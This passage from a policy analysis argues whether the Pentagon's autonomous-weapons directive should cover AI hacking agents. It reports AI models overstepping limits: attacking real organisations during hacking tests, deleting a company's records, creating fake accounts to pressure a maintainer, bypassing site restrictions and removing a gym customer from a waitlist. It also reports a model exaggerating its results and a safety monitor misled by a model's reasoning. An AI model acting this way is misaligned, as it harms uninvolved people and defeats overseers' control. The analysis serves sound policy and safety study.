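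The lexicon describes a similar problem with human operators. If a target changes at the last minute and the approved tool stops working, an operator may need to improvise commands. USSTRATCOM left open whether each improvised technique needed its own legal review or whether the military should rely on the operator's training and judgment. The directive would rule out relying on an AI agent's judgment in this way, because it defines an operator as a person. Anything the agent improvised would count as weapon behaviour, and the Pentagon would have to test it.

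Testers could run the agent on hundreds of different simulated grids and count how often it broke its limits. This would give officials an estimate of the risk, not proof that the agent was safe. An estimate might be acceptable, because the directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. Officials would need much stronger evidence for the grid agent than for the logistics agent.

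Explainability is also difficult. Officials must check that the weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, though their list has no separate item for explainability. The general duties also require technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. A log of the grid agent's commands would make an audit possible, but it would not explain why the agent chose one substation over another, and the reasons a model writes down are not always what produced its decision. Still, the principles require only an "appropriate" understanding of the technology, so officials could decide that a complete log and good test results were enough.

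The operator must also get clear feedback on the weapon's status, but every message the grid agent sends from inside the control network could expose it. The agent probably wouldn't be disqualified just for staying silent, since the directive also allows for missiles that nobody can contact after launch. But the officials could rely less on an operator to notice a mistake, so they would have more reason to insist on strict limits built into the agent.

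Finally, before the Pentagon fields a weapon, it must show that it can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Developers can change an agent's instructions or block certain commands within minutes. If the fault comes from the underlying AI model, they may have to retrain it, which takes longer and can alter other behaviour they had already tested.

### When would a new AI model need fresh approval?

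An approved weapon that is substantially changed needs both approvals again, but the directive sets no threshold for a substantial change. The table shows how the rule would most plausibly apply if the officials had approved the grid agent for one country's grid, with one AI model.

| Change to the grid agent | Fresh senior approval? |
|---|---|
| A different set of breakers on the same grid | No |
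| A small software fix, with the same AI model | Probably not |
| More training for the same model | Depends on how much its behaviour changes |
| A new AI model | Probably yes |
| Use against another country's grid with different equipment | Probably yes |

USSTRATCOM's lexicon similarly distinguished reconfiguring a weapon from redesigning it. An operator needed no new tests to change settings that the developers had built in and tested, but a change to the weapon itself required repeating the tests. The lexicon warned that people might skip this retesting. Giving the grid agent a new list of breakers is reconfiguration if testers have already tried it with many such lists, while replacing its AI model is redesign.

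A new model would usually need fresh approval because the model makes the choices that the officials had to judge, such as which breakers to open and when to stop. The old tests were run on a different model, and the new one may make mistakes that the old one never made, even if it is better on average.

However, the officials' wording of the first approval can affect whether a replacement model needs another senior review. If they approve the agent with one named version of a model, almost any replacement would fall outside the approval. They could instead approve the agent with any model that passes a fixed set of tests and keeps to the same limits, which would let a developer replace the model several times without another senior review. The directive seems to allow either approach. Approving one named version would also require the Pentagon to control the version it uses, since a company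 that hosted the model could otherwise update it without anyone in the military noticing.

After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must be tested, even if it needs no new approval. Testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. They must also identify any new "operating states", or things the system can be doing at a given moment. A missile might have states for searching, tracking and attacking. An AI model has no built-in list of states, but developers could define them in the software around it, such as exploring the network, waiting, opening breakers and withdrawing. They could then test whether a new model moved between these states when it should not.

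The agent's old test results might also become unreliable if the enemy changed, for example if the grid's operators installed new defences. The rule on fresh approval wouldn't apply, because it covers only modified weapons, so the Pentagon would have to rely on the directive's separate monitoring requirement to catch the problem.

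## What are the reasons for extending review to AI hacking agents?

Hardly anyone has publicly urged the Pentagon to delete the cyber exclusion. Louis Perez, a French scholar of international law, comes closest in a chapter of Cristiano, Broeders and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and International Conflict in Cyberspace* (2023). He reviewed countries' positions in United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons and found that several of their definitions were broad enough to include hacking tools. Outside experts had said at the talks that autonomous weapons would probably appear in cyberspace first, but Portugal was the only country that had explicitly mentioned uses such as breaking into networks.

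Perez was writing about international law and did not ask the Pentagon to change its directive. Most of the other arguments for changing the directive are inferences from what AI agents have done in the past year or so and from the damage older malware did without AI.

### Hacking tools that choose their own steps

When the Pentagon wrote the first directive, developers usually decided in advance what a hacking tool would do. Stuxnet spread by itself, but it looked for one particular arrangement of industrial controllers and then ran a routine written for it. Perez notes that some writers therefore call it automated rather than autonomous. Testers with a copy of the equipment could have seen nearly everything it would ever do.

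Testers learn much less from reading an AI hacking agent's code, or watching it run once, than they would with older tools. This suggests an argument for ending the exclusion, since the directive's testing and review duties are meant for weapons whose choices nobody can fully foresee, and some hacking tools now fit that description. Nobody seems to have published this argument about the exclusion itself, but there is now strong evidence that the tools have changed.

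In August 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, an early demonstration of autonomous hacking. Without human help, seven computer systems looked for flaws in unfamiliar programs, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. A system called Mayhem won the $2 million prize, then entered a contest against teams of human hackers and came last. DARPA had built a simplified operating system for the event, so the result was weak evidence of how such systems would perform on real networks.

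In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to hack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points per campaign. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported login details that did not work. The attackers chose the organisations themselves, so the system may have been closer to semi-autonomous than autonomous in the directive's terms.

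In a September 2026 report on more recent misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the risk from AI is more pronounced across the whole course of an intrusion than in the development of new exploits, which many commentators focus on. It said that attackers using AI can work faster throughout an intrusion, on more targets and with fewer resources.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) more directly measures models' ability to carry out a whole attack. It places them in simulated networks called "cyber ranges", where they start with a foothold in the network and must complete the attack on their own. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder. The other, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an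 industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In AISI's 2026 tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. It was the first model to complete both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

These ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended network because AISI did not include active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. But models have improved since then. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that an unreleased model built against some of the world's most widely used software, including browsers and operating systems. The attacks needed little or no action by the victim.

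AISI found that models anyone can download matched the best closed models of four to five months earlier on a set of 70 shorter hacking tasks, though it cautioned that they might not repeat the latest jumps. A military unit could therefore build a fairly capable agent without buying one from a contractor. The agent might then never go through the purchasing decisions where someone would normally ask about testing.

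A stronger reason to review AI hacking agents than their greater skill is that excluding cyber has more serious drawbacks now than it did in 2012. How much more serious depends on what agents do when nobody is directing them. The change in technology doesn't show that the 2012 drafters made a mistake, since they left cyber out as a compromise to get a policy agreed. Skill alone doesn't justify review because human hackers improvise too, and the Pentagon relies on training, supervision and orders to control them.

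### Agents have attacked the wrong targets

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed something like an unintended engagement, in which AI agents in hacking tests acted against outsiders nobody had meant to target.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which its first search had missed.

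The same outside company built all four of Anthropic's tests. Each test put the model in a fictional scenario where its task was to break into another machine and retrieve a secret. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a setup error. The instructions also put no limits on where it could look.

| Model | What it attacked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
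| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Anyone who installed a booby-trapped software package that it had published. 15 outside systems ran it | It used one victim's login details to get into that company's database |
| An internal research model | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | It stopped after concluding that the company was real |
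| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations, after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic had not yet investigated this case in depth by September |

The Opus 4.7 case looks most like a military mistake. An agent ordered to attack one organisation attacked another with the same name, got into a database of real records and deleted some. The Mythos 5 case is more like collateral damage. Its victim was a security company whose scanner automatically installed the package, and the model had no information that the company existed. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

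Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test setup, since the models had reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. But after a longer investigation, it concluded in September that its models had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

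Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30 percent. The company is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

AISI's incident happened between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test involving several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, Cyber Daily reported. AISI counted 19 such actions. All of them failed, with no known harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI's *Incident Report*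 explains that AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to find out what they could do under permissive conditions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They put models in simulated copies of the original test and in 100 other scenarios where a model has a hacking task and might attack somebody unconnected with it. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results.

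None of these were military agents, and it is hard to know how much the results apply to military ones. The tests are more relevant than most research on commercial models because the models ran without some of the usual safeguards against hacking, and a military agent could hardly do its job with those safeguards. But the instructions were much vaguer than a military order should be. According to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, nobody had explicitly told AISI's agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. A military operator would name a target and set limits.

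Clear orders would probably help. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. But Mythos 5 was less responsive to evidence of harm, so the benefit of clearer orders may differ between models. Finding out would require testing the particular model.

### Unintended actions in ordinary work

Some unintended actions have had nothing to do with hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds:

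- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a token or fee that protected data;
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States, and Anthropic briefed the White House. In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The cases described in detail came from tasks such as web research and form filling. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking tests. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

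*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes a similar case from everyday use. An Australian asked an agent running on Claude to book him a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book months further ahead than the software allowed, and then removed another customer from a waiting list, which he had not asked it to do.

These cases are weak evidence about military tools, because a commercial assistant getting around a paywall is very different from a weapon attacking the wrong power station, and a military developer might train the model differently. But the cases make it harder to blame the summer's incidents entirely on badly designed hacking tests, since here too the agent kept going when it met an obstacle. A contractor's agent built on a general-purpose model could inherit this tendency.

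Anthropic's experience also gives good reason to doubt that review would catch such problems. Its checks before release did not show that Mythos 5 could misbehave this badly. If the company that trained the model missed the problem, three Pentagon officials reading a test report could easily miss it too. Monitoring the agent's reasoning can also fail. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated.

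This is a serious objection, but the failure had a fairly specific cause. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. Once it built such exercises, it could measure the problem and compare models. A rule requiring realistic testing would not guarantee that testers thought of the right exercise beforehand, but it would at least make somebody responsible for trying, and for rerunning the known exercises on each new model.

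### Physical damage and damage beyond the target

Older malware shows how much harm a hacking tool can do when it works roughly as designed. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The security company Symantec estimated that it had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, around 40 percent of them outside Iran. It is not known to have caused physical damage anywhere else, because its sabotage routine ran only on the controllers it was built to target.

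NotPetya had no such limits. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Within hours it had spread to companies around the world, making the computers it reached unusable. It hit the shipping firm Maersk, which put its losses at up to $300 million, and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

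Stuxnet's developers programmed their worm to check its target, but NotPetya's developers did not. That design decision, made before anyone ordered the release of either program, largely determined how much damage each could do. Officials consider such decisions in the first of the directive's two senior reviews. Perez considers Stuxnet's spread outside Iran a worrying result of the lack of human control, whether one calls the worm autonomous or merely automated.

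The examples are weaker evidence about AI because neither program used it, and an agent that examined each machine before acting could be more careful than a worm. Russia may also not have cared about the wider damage, and no testing rule would have changed that. In the United States, a lawyer should already reject a destructive program that spreads uncontrollably through civilian systems.

Severe cases are also rare. Cristiano and colleagues write that conflict in cyberspace consists mostly of low-impact hacking, espionage, disinformation and surveillance. There is no public record of a military AI agent causing physical damage.

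That record may soon stop being a good guide, since an AI model can now complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Even so, the possibility of physical harm is a much stronger reason to review an agent built to open circuit breakers than one built to shut down supply servers for two days.

### Could automated attacks escalate too fast to stop?

Scharre fears that two countries' automated systems could respond to each other and escalate into a "flash war" before people can intervene. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared this to the stock market, where trading programs act within milliseconds and have caused "flash crashes". In one crash, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost about 9 percent of its value, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too sharply, but Scharre points out that nobody can call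 a timeout in a war.

Competition could push militaries in this direction even if they don't want it. Scharre quotes Robert Work, the former Deputy Secretary of Defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre also thinks people handle vague orders better than AI systems do. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves without starting a war and trust them to work out what that means. He is not sure an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

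Scharre was talking about war in general, mainly about drones and missiles, and he expected the change to take several decades. Hacking agents could bring it about sooner because nothing has to be built or moved. A defensive program might, for example, follow an intruder to a foreign server and disable it. If the intruder was using a server that belonged to a third country, the program has attacked a bystander, whose own defences may then respond. This extension of Scharre's argument is plausible but speculative.

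There is little evidence either way. No publicly known exchange between automated hacking tools has led to armed conflict. Healey's view that cyber conflicts develop slowly offers some reassurance, but it dates from 2012, long before AI agents.

Experiments have mostly examined a different question. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five models tested sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But those models are now old, and making national policy in a game is very different from breaking into networks.

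Even if the danger of escalation is real, reviewing American weapons one at a time would reduce it only a little. Escalation depends on both sides, and the Pentagon cannot test an enemy's system together with its own. Tests against an adversary who adapts might reveal that an agent overreacts. Officials could also require the agent to pause after a certain number of targets until a person decides whether to continue. These precautions would be useful, but escalation seems a better argument for careful rules of engagement, or for talks between governments, than for bringing hacking agents under this directive.

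### Flaws that every mission shares

The last argument, an inference that nobody appears to have published, rests on the difference between approving a tool and approving an operation. When programmers wrote a tool like Stuxnet for a single target, the officials who approved the mission more or less approved the tool as well. An AI hacking agent can be used in many missions against different targets, and a flaw in its underlying model would be present in all of them.

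AISI's incident shows why someone looking at missions individually could miss such a flaw. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. An official who examined one run would most likely have found nothing wrong. If an agent had the same 8 percent chance of going astray in every mission, and each mission were independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 20 missions would be:

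1 − (1 − 10/122)^20 ≈ 0.82

That is about 82 percent. The calculation is only an illustration, because AISI's figure combines several models in one unusual test, and a real mission could be much safer or more dangerous. Real failures also may not be independent. All four Opus 4.7 runs in Anthropic's incident attacked the same wrong company, so an agent that makes a mistake once may well repeat it in similar situations.

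Anthropic found its four incidents by searching records in bulk. After the first search missed one, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A person approving a single mission has no comparable records unless someone else has collected the agent's results across many uses. The directive assigns that work to the military services, but only for weapons within its scope.

Updates add to the difficulty. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both of AISI's ranges was newer than the one AISI had reported on earlier, and AISI warned that its estimates can change considerably with later versions of the same model. Officials who approved a mission in March might therefore be relying on a different agent in June, even if it had the same name.

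There are reasonable arguments for approving each mission separately. A commander who knows the target may notice risks that no general test would reveal, and people can pass on what went wrong in earlier missions. U.S. Cyber Command may already keep records of each tool's faults under rules that are not public. Approving the tool itself could also make people careless if they assumed that a Pentagon-approved agent was safe for their mission.

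These points are good reasons to keep mission approval, as the Pentagon does for missiles, but the agent still needs to be tested across many networks. Without those tests, the officials approving a mission cannot reliably estimate how often the agent goes wrong.

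## What are the reasons for leaving them out?

An AI hacking agent could need thorough testing even if Directive 3000.09 doesn't need to cover it. The official reason for leaving cyber out, which DefenseScoop reported in 2023, is that other policies already govern it, though the public ones serve only part of the directive's purpose. Officials rarely discuss the exclusion itself, so most of the other possible reasons are inferred from what they and others have said about cyber operations and weapons reviews in general.

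### Most military hacking uses no force

The directive is about the use of force, but military hackers mostly collect intelligence, get into networks they may want to use later, or defend their own. The AI agents that the Army has described in public mostly do this kind of work. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a task force at Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team, a defensive unit, made up of agents with jobs such as network analyst and data engineer. A rule written for missiles would be poorly suited to programs that read log files, although the command also uses AI to attack networks, according to its head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank.

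Some of the directive's rules also address a lack of human supervision, which is less often a problem with hacking agents. Horowitz told the interviewer Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that effective autonomous weapons generally won't have data links or access to the cloud, so nobody can supervise them after launch. A hacking agent usually needs a network connection to do its job, and its AI model can run on American computers while its commands travel to the target. People can then watch what it does and cut it off, unless it works alone inside a closed network.

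One answer is to cover only tools meant to disrupt, damage or destroy something. Deleting the cyber exclusion would nearly achieve this, because the directive separately excludes systems that are not weapons. The Pentagon also wants more of the tools this would cover. Katie Sutton, its top civilian official for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). She talked about using cyber tools to deny enemies their data at the start of a physical fight. That month, officials were previewing a cyber strategy that emphasised offensive operations (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*).

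It is hard to know how often the military already uses such tools. President Trump said a cyberattack caused the power cuts during the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Experts told CyberScoop that hackers may have been involved, but that the visible physical attacks alone could explain the blackout.

A more serious weakness of limiting the rule to destructive tools is that it would not cover agents built for another purpose that destroy data anyway. In Anthropic's incidents, the models were supposed to retrieve a secret, which is closer to spying than to sabotage, yet one of them deleted a real company's records. The Pentagon could extend the rule to any agent able to change data on the machines it enters, but that would include most agents, and a weapons directive would then govern a lot of espionage.

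The objection that the directive does not suit cyberspace capabilities is therefore partly right. Some of the failures that make review attractive are not uses of force, and the directive is a poor place to deal with them, though it does suit an agent built to open circuit breakers.

### Exploits expire

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. It stops working on any machine that installs the maker's patch for that flaw. The directive ties senior review to two points in the purchasing process, so a slow review could use up much of an exploit's useful life.

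RAND, a research organisation, estimated these lifespans for the Marine Corps' Joint Cyber Weapons programme. Its report, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* (Tierney, Wilson and colleagues), examined 233 flaws, most of which attackers had used before a patch existed. It measured "operational time" from the last major software update before someone discovered the flaw to the release of the patch.

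| Type of software | Flaws studied | Median operational time |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for building websites and apps | 16 | 58 days |
| Desktop software, including browsers | 98 | 63 days |
| Desktop operating systems | 60 | 82 days |
| Phones and their apps | 20 | 91 days |
| Internet services and websites | 4 | 160 days |
| Industrial control systems | 8 | 167 days |
| Firewalls and other security products | 9 | 179 days |
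| Corporate network and email systems | 10 | 510 days |
| Home routers and connected devices | 8 | 1,169 days |

These are rough estimates. The date a flaw first appeared is usually unknown, so the researchers used the date of the last major update instead. Some categories contain very few cases. Flaws that defenders caught attackers using may have had shorter lives than flaws nobody noticed. The figures also leave out the time owners take to install a patch, during which an exploit can still work.

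An earlier RAND study found that flaws lasted much longer, 6.9 years on average, and that developers needed a median of 22 days to turn one into a working exploit, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). The study covered more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, about 40 percent of them still unknown to the public. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, SiliconANGLE (2017) reported.

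Lillian Ablon, one of the study's researchers, also estimated that outsiders find 5.7 percent of the flaws someone else is keeping secret each year (slides for *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017). At that rate, the military would lose about one flaw in 18 during a year-long review.

The earlier study is probably the better guide to a government's secret stockpile, because the software flaws it examined came from a research group that had kept many of them private. But both datasets end before AI models became good at finding flaws in widely used software, so exploits probably stop working sooner now.

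The directive sets no deadline for a senior review, and there is no known public figure for how long one takes. Nobody outside the Pentagon can therefore say how many exploits would expire during a review.

Reviewing every exploit would be impractical. In RAND's model of the Marine Corps programme, developers produce 20 new cyber capabilities a year, of which three-quarters are exploits and the rest are implants and payloads. Two senior approvals for each capability would mean 40 decisions a year for one programme in one service. RAND estimated that even without such reviews, keeping at least five weapons working would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years.

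But the directive wouldn't have to require a senior review of each new exploit, because the weapon system is the whole agent and an exploit is only its means of getting in. Officials could approve a class of agents once, and developers could then add exploits as long as the agent stayed within its approved limits. The directive tells testers to use automated tools whenever feasible to check later software changes, so a small change might not need a long trial. An AI agent that can find its own way into a network also depends less on any one flaw staying unpatched.

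Updating the AI model is a harder problem. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that testing a weapon based on machine learning can take longer than building its next version. Even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. If review begins only when the weapon is ready to deploy, any defect found may force developers to redo every later version built on the one under review.

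Wood and Hamilton write about autonomous weapons in general, and they want to keep the review. They propose putting legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that the review takes place during development. The companies could decide when to ask for advice. This arrangement might suit hacking agents, particularly if the military also put advisers in its own development teams. New models would still need testing, but the testers would have less to learn at the end.

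The Deputy Secretary could also save time by waiving senior review, since a commander might urgently need a tool before its exploit stops working. But Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes", and a unit that needed one every few weeks would hardly be subject to senior review. A waiver also might not save much time, because the weapon would still need testing, which Wood and Hamilton's account suggests is the slow part.

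### Defence at machine speed

Military cyber leaders say they need AI to keep up with attackers. In November 2026, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, said the department must conduct defensive operations "agentically", using AI agents, or it would not keep pace with adversaries who use AI to attack (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*).

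U.S. Cyber Command's budget also shows the change. Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that the command requested $5 million for a project called "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027. According to the budget documents, the AI should help operators respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve".

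In October, Eubank said an AI agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). His claim is about analysis and includes no figures on the quality of the work, so it is only indirect evidence about responding to an attack. Through Project Griffin, which attracted more than 100 submissions from industry, the Army is also buying agents to defend its networks.

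The need for speed seems real, but senior review would not slow an agent's response to an attack, because officials would review the agent before the military put it into use. Review could delay the introduction of a new agent or a major update, which is the same timing problem that affects offensive tools.

The directive already exempts some supervised defensive weapons, such as Phalanx, from senior review, and defensive software could in principle get similar treatment. However, the exemption is for the local defence of places like bases and ships, and its wording doesn't fit software well.

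An agent that only blocks malware on a base's own network probably wouldn't need an exemption. Disabling an attacker's server in another country would be hard to call local defence, although the separate exemption for non-lethal force might apply.

An agent also probably doesn't count as operator-supervised if it can disable dozens of servers before its operator has read the first alert. The Pentagon could rewrite the exemption for cyber defence, but an agent that acts outside its own network faster than anyone can stop it is a good candidate for closer review.

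Stanton and Eubank argued for automation, but not for less testing. Stanton warned his audience that automating a configuration change in their own networks could have serious knock-on effects. Eubank said that all of his command's AI work currently has a human in the loop. The task force trains its agents in a closed test environment, then gradually lets them onto the Army's network. According to DefenseScoop, Eubank told the conference that none "have strayed to this point" and that the command would loosen its restrictions as the agents learned.

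Ceder writes that a governance board inside Army Cyber Command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. This suggests that a command can review agents while expanding their use. But the board belongs to the organisation that wants the agents, and it seems to rule on individual tasks, so it is weaker evidence that three senior officials elsewhere in the Pentagon could keep up with such reviews.

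### Would review expose secret methods?

An exploit may stop working after an enemy learns that it exists, because the target's owner can fix the flaw, whereas a missile usually still works. Every additional person who knows about an exploit therefore creates some risk, and the directive could add quite a few people. Its working group has representatives from ten offices, including the Pentagon's general counsel, its operational testers and several parts of the Joint Staff.

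Leaked hacking tools can also do enormous harm. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit widely attributed to the National Security Agency. Two months later the NotPetya malware used it to spread.

Even so, the Pentagon already applies the directive to weapons it refuses to discuss, as DefenseScoop found in 2023. All members of the working group must be federal employees or active-duty service members, which excludes contractors. The Pentagon could restrict access further for a particularly sensitive tool.

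Reviewers also wouldn't need to see most of what makes an exploit valuable. They could judge an agent by its limits, how often it broke them in testing and what damage it could do, without knowing which flaw it uses to get in. The target's identity would be harder to hide, since a realistic test of an agent meant for one country's grid has to imitate that grid. Officials could partly avoid this problem by approving the agent for a type of equipment rather than a specific target.

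The government has also accepted a similar risk for the flaws themselves. Under rules the White House published in 2017, officials from several departments decide together whether to keep a newly discovered flaw secret or report it to the software's maker. Secrecy is a good reason to keep the group of reviewers small, but a much weaker reason to exclude everyone outside the unit that built the tool.

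### Rivals may not follow the same rules

Reviewing its own hacking agents could leave the United States behind if China and Russia deploy theirs without such checks. Both countries have used highly automated tools, China in a hacking campaign with Claude and Russia in its release of NotPetya. DefenseScoop reported in September 2026 that Stanton had called the ways an adversary could use cyber agents "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity".

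This evidence indicates what the two countries are willing to do, but it does not show what testing or approval either government requires before an operation. Even the Chinese group kept people involved at important points, and NotPetya was not an AI agent.

The directive mainly requires the military to show that autonomous weapons work and that people can use them lawfully. The argument from rivalry would be more persuasive if the directive banned them. Horowitz told Schneider that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, and that unreliable weapons by definition don't work well. NotPetya is an extreme example of an unreliable weapon, since it damaged a major Russian oil company.

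The Pentagon also reviews autonomous missiles without waiting for China or Russia to adopt the same policy. Competition is a reason to avoid delays that add little, and perhaps to accept more risk in a war, but it is a weak reason to skip tests that might reveal that an agent attacks the wrong network.

### Has senior review improved any weapon?

The Pentagon does not disclose the results of its reviews, so there is very little public evidence of their effect, and nobody outside the Pentagon can point to a weapon that the three officials made safer or stopped.

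Horowitz argues that the process prompts senior leaders to take an extra look at weapons that might raise concerns, and that it can give troops more confidence in the weapons they receive. Both benefits are plausible, but he gives no example of either. He also says the review relies on existing rules, which supports his view that it imposes no undue burden but makes its added benefit look smaller.

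Including cyberspace capabilities in the directive could discourage the military from using them. Horowitz writes that myths about the directive have held back the military's use of autonomy because people feared bureaucratic limits that did not exist. If the directive covered cyber, a small unit might abandon a useful defensive tool rather than find out whether it needed approval.

Senior review might also stop far more hacking agents than its supporters intend. Horowitz told Schneider in 2026 that he found it hard to imagine weapons run by large language models passing the Pentagon's review, and that it is difficult to work out how to test such models. He was talking about physical weapons that carry a model on board, and models have improved since. But if officials took the same view of hacking agents, extending senior review to them could amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban,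 but the Pentagon should decide on one openly instead of reaching it through a review process.

Review may be useful despite the lack of public results. Developers who know they must answer to three senior officials may test a weapon more carefully, and outsiders would never see the difference. The yearly reports that Congress now requires could eventually provide better evidence, at least to members who can read the classified parts.

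For AI hacking agents, the evidence for testing is stronger than the evidence for senior approval. Anthropic's tests showed large differences in how readily its models took harmful actions, which an official choosing between models would want to know. But those results don't show that the official has to be an under secretary, or that three people have to agree. A lower-ranking official with relevant expertise and the power to reject the tool might do as well, and could probably decide faster.

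### Which objections apply to any review?

Some of these objections would apply to any outside check on AI hacking agents. Others mostly concern the directive's definitions, the senior approvals it requires or its place in the purchasing process.

| Objection | Does it count against any review? | Does it count against the directive's form of review? |
|---|---|---|
| Most military hacking uses no force | No. A different rule could cover spying agents too | Yes, except for agents that clearly work as weapons |
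| Exploits expire and tools change | Slightly, because all testing takes time | Yes, especially if each major update needs two senior approvals |
| Defence must be fast | Slightly, because updates may have to wait | Somewhat, because the defensive exemption fits software badly |
| Review exposes secrets | Yes, but restricting access reduces the risk | Somewhat more, because ten offices take part |
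| Rivals may not have similar rules | Yes, but weakly, since tests can also make a weapon more effective | No more than against any other review |
| The benefit is unproven | Only weakly against testing | Yes, against approval by three senior officials |

The objections about secrecy and rivalry apply most directly to any review, but the Pentagon already accepts both risks for physical weapons. The objections about fit and time are more persuasive, though they are mainly reasons to change who reviews hacking agents and when. Someone could accept both and still want every destructive agent to pass realistic tests before the military uses it.

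## Would the 2026 rewrite or Congress bring cyber systems under review?

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, but his order did not mention cyber. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update yet. A Senate bill would bring lethal hacking tools under review but leave out nonlethal ones. A Senate committee has adopted most of that bill, but it has not become law.

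### The order to rewrite the directive

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to issue the update, which made it due on 3 September. The White House also ordered a review of the directive every year, instead of the Pentagon's usual every ten years. The update is supposed to keep pace with AI and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to change which systems the directive covers.

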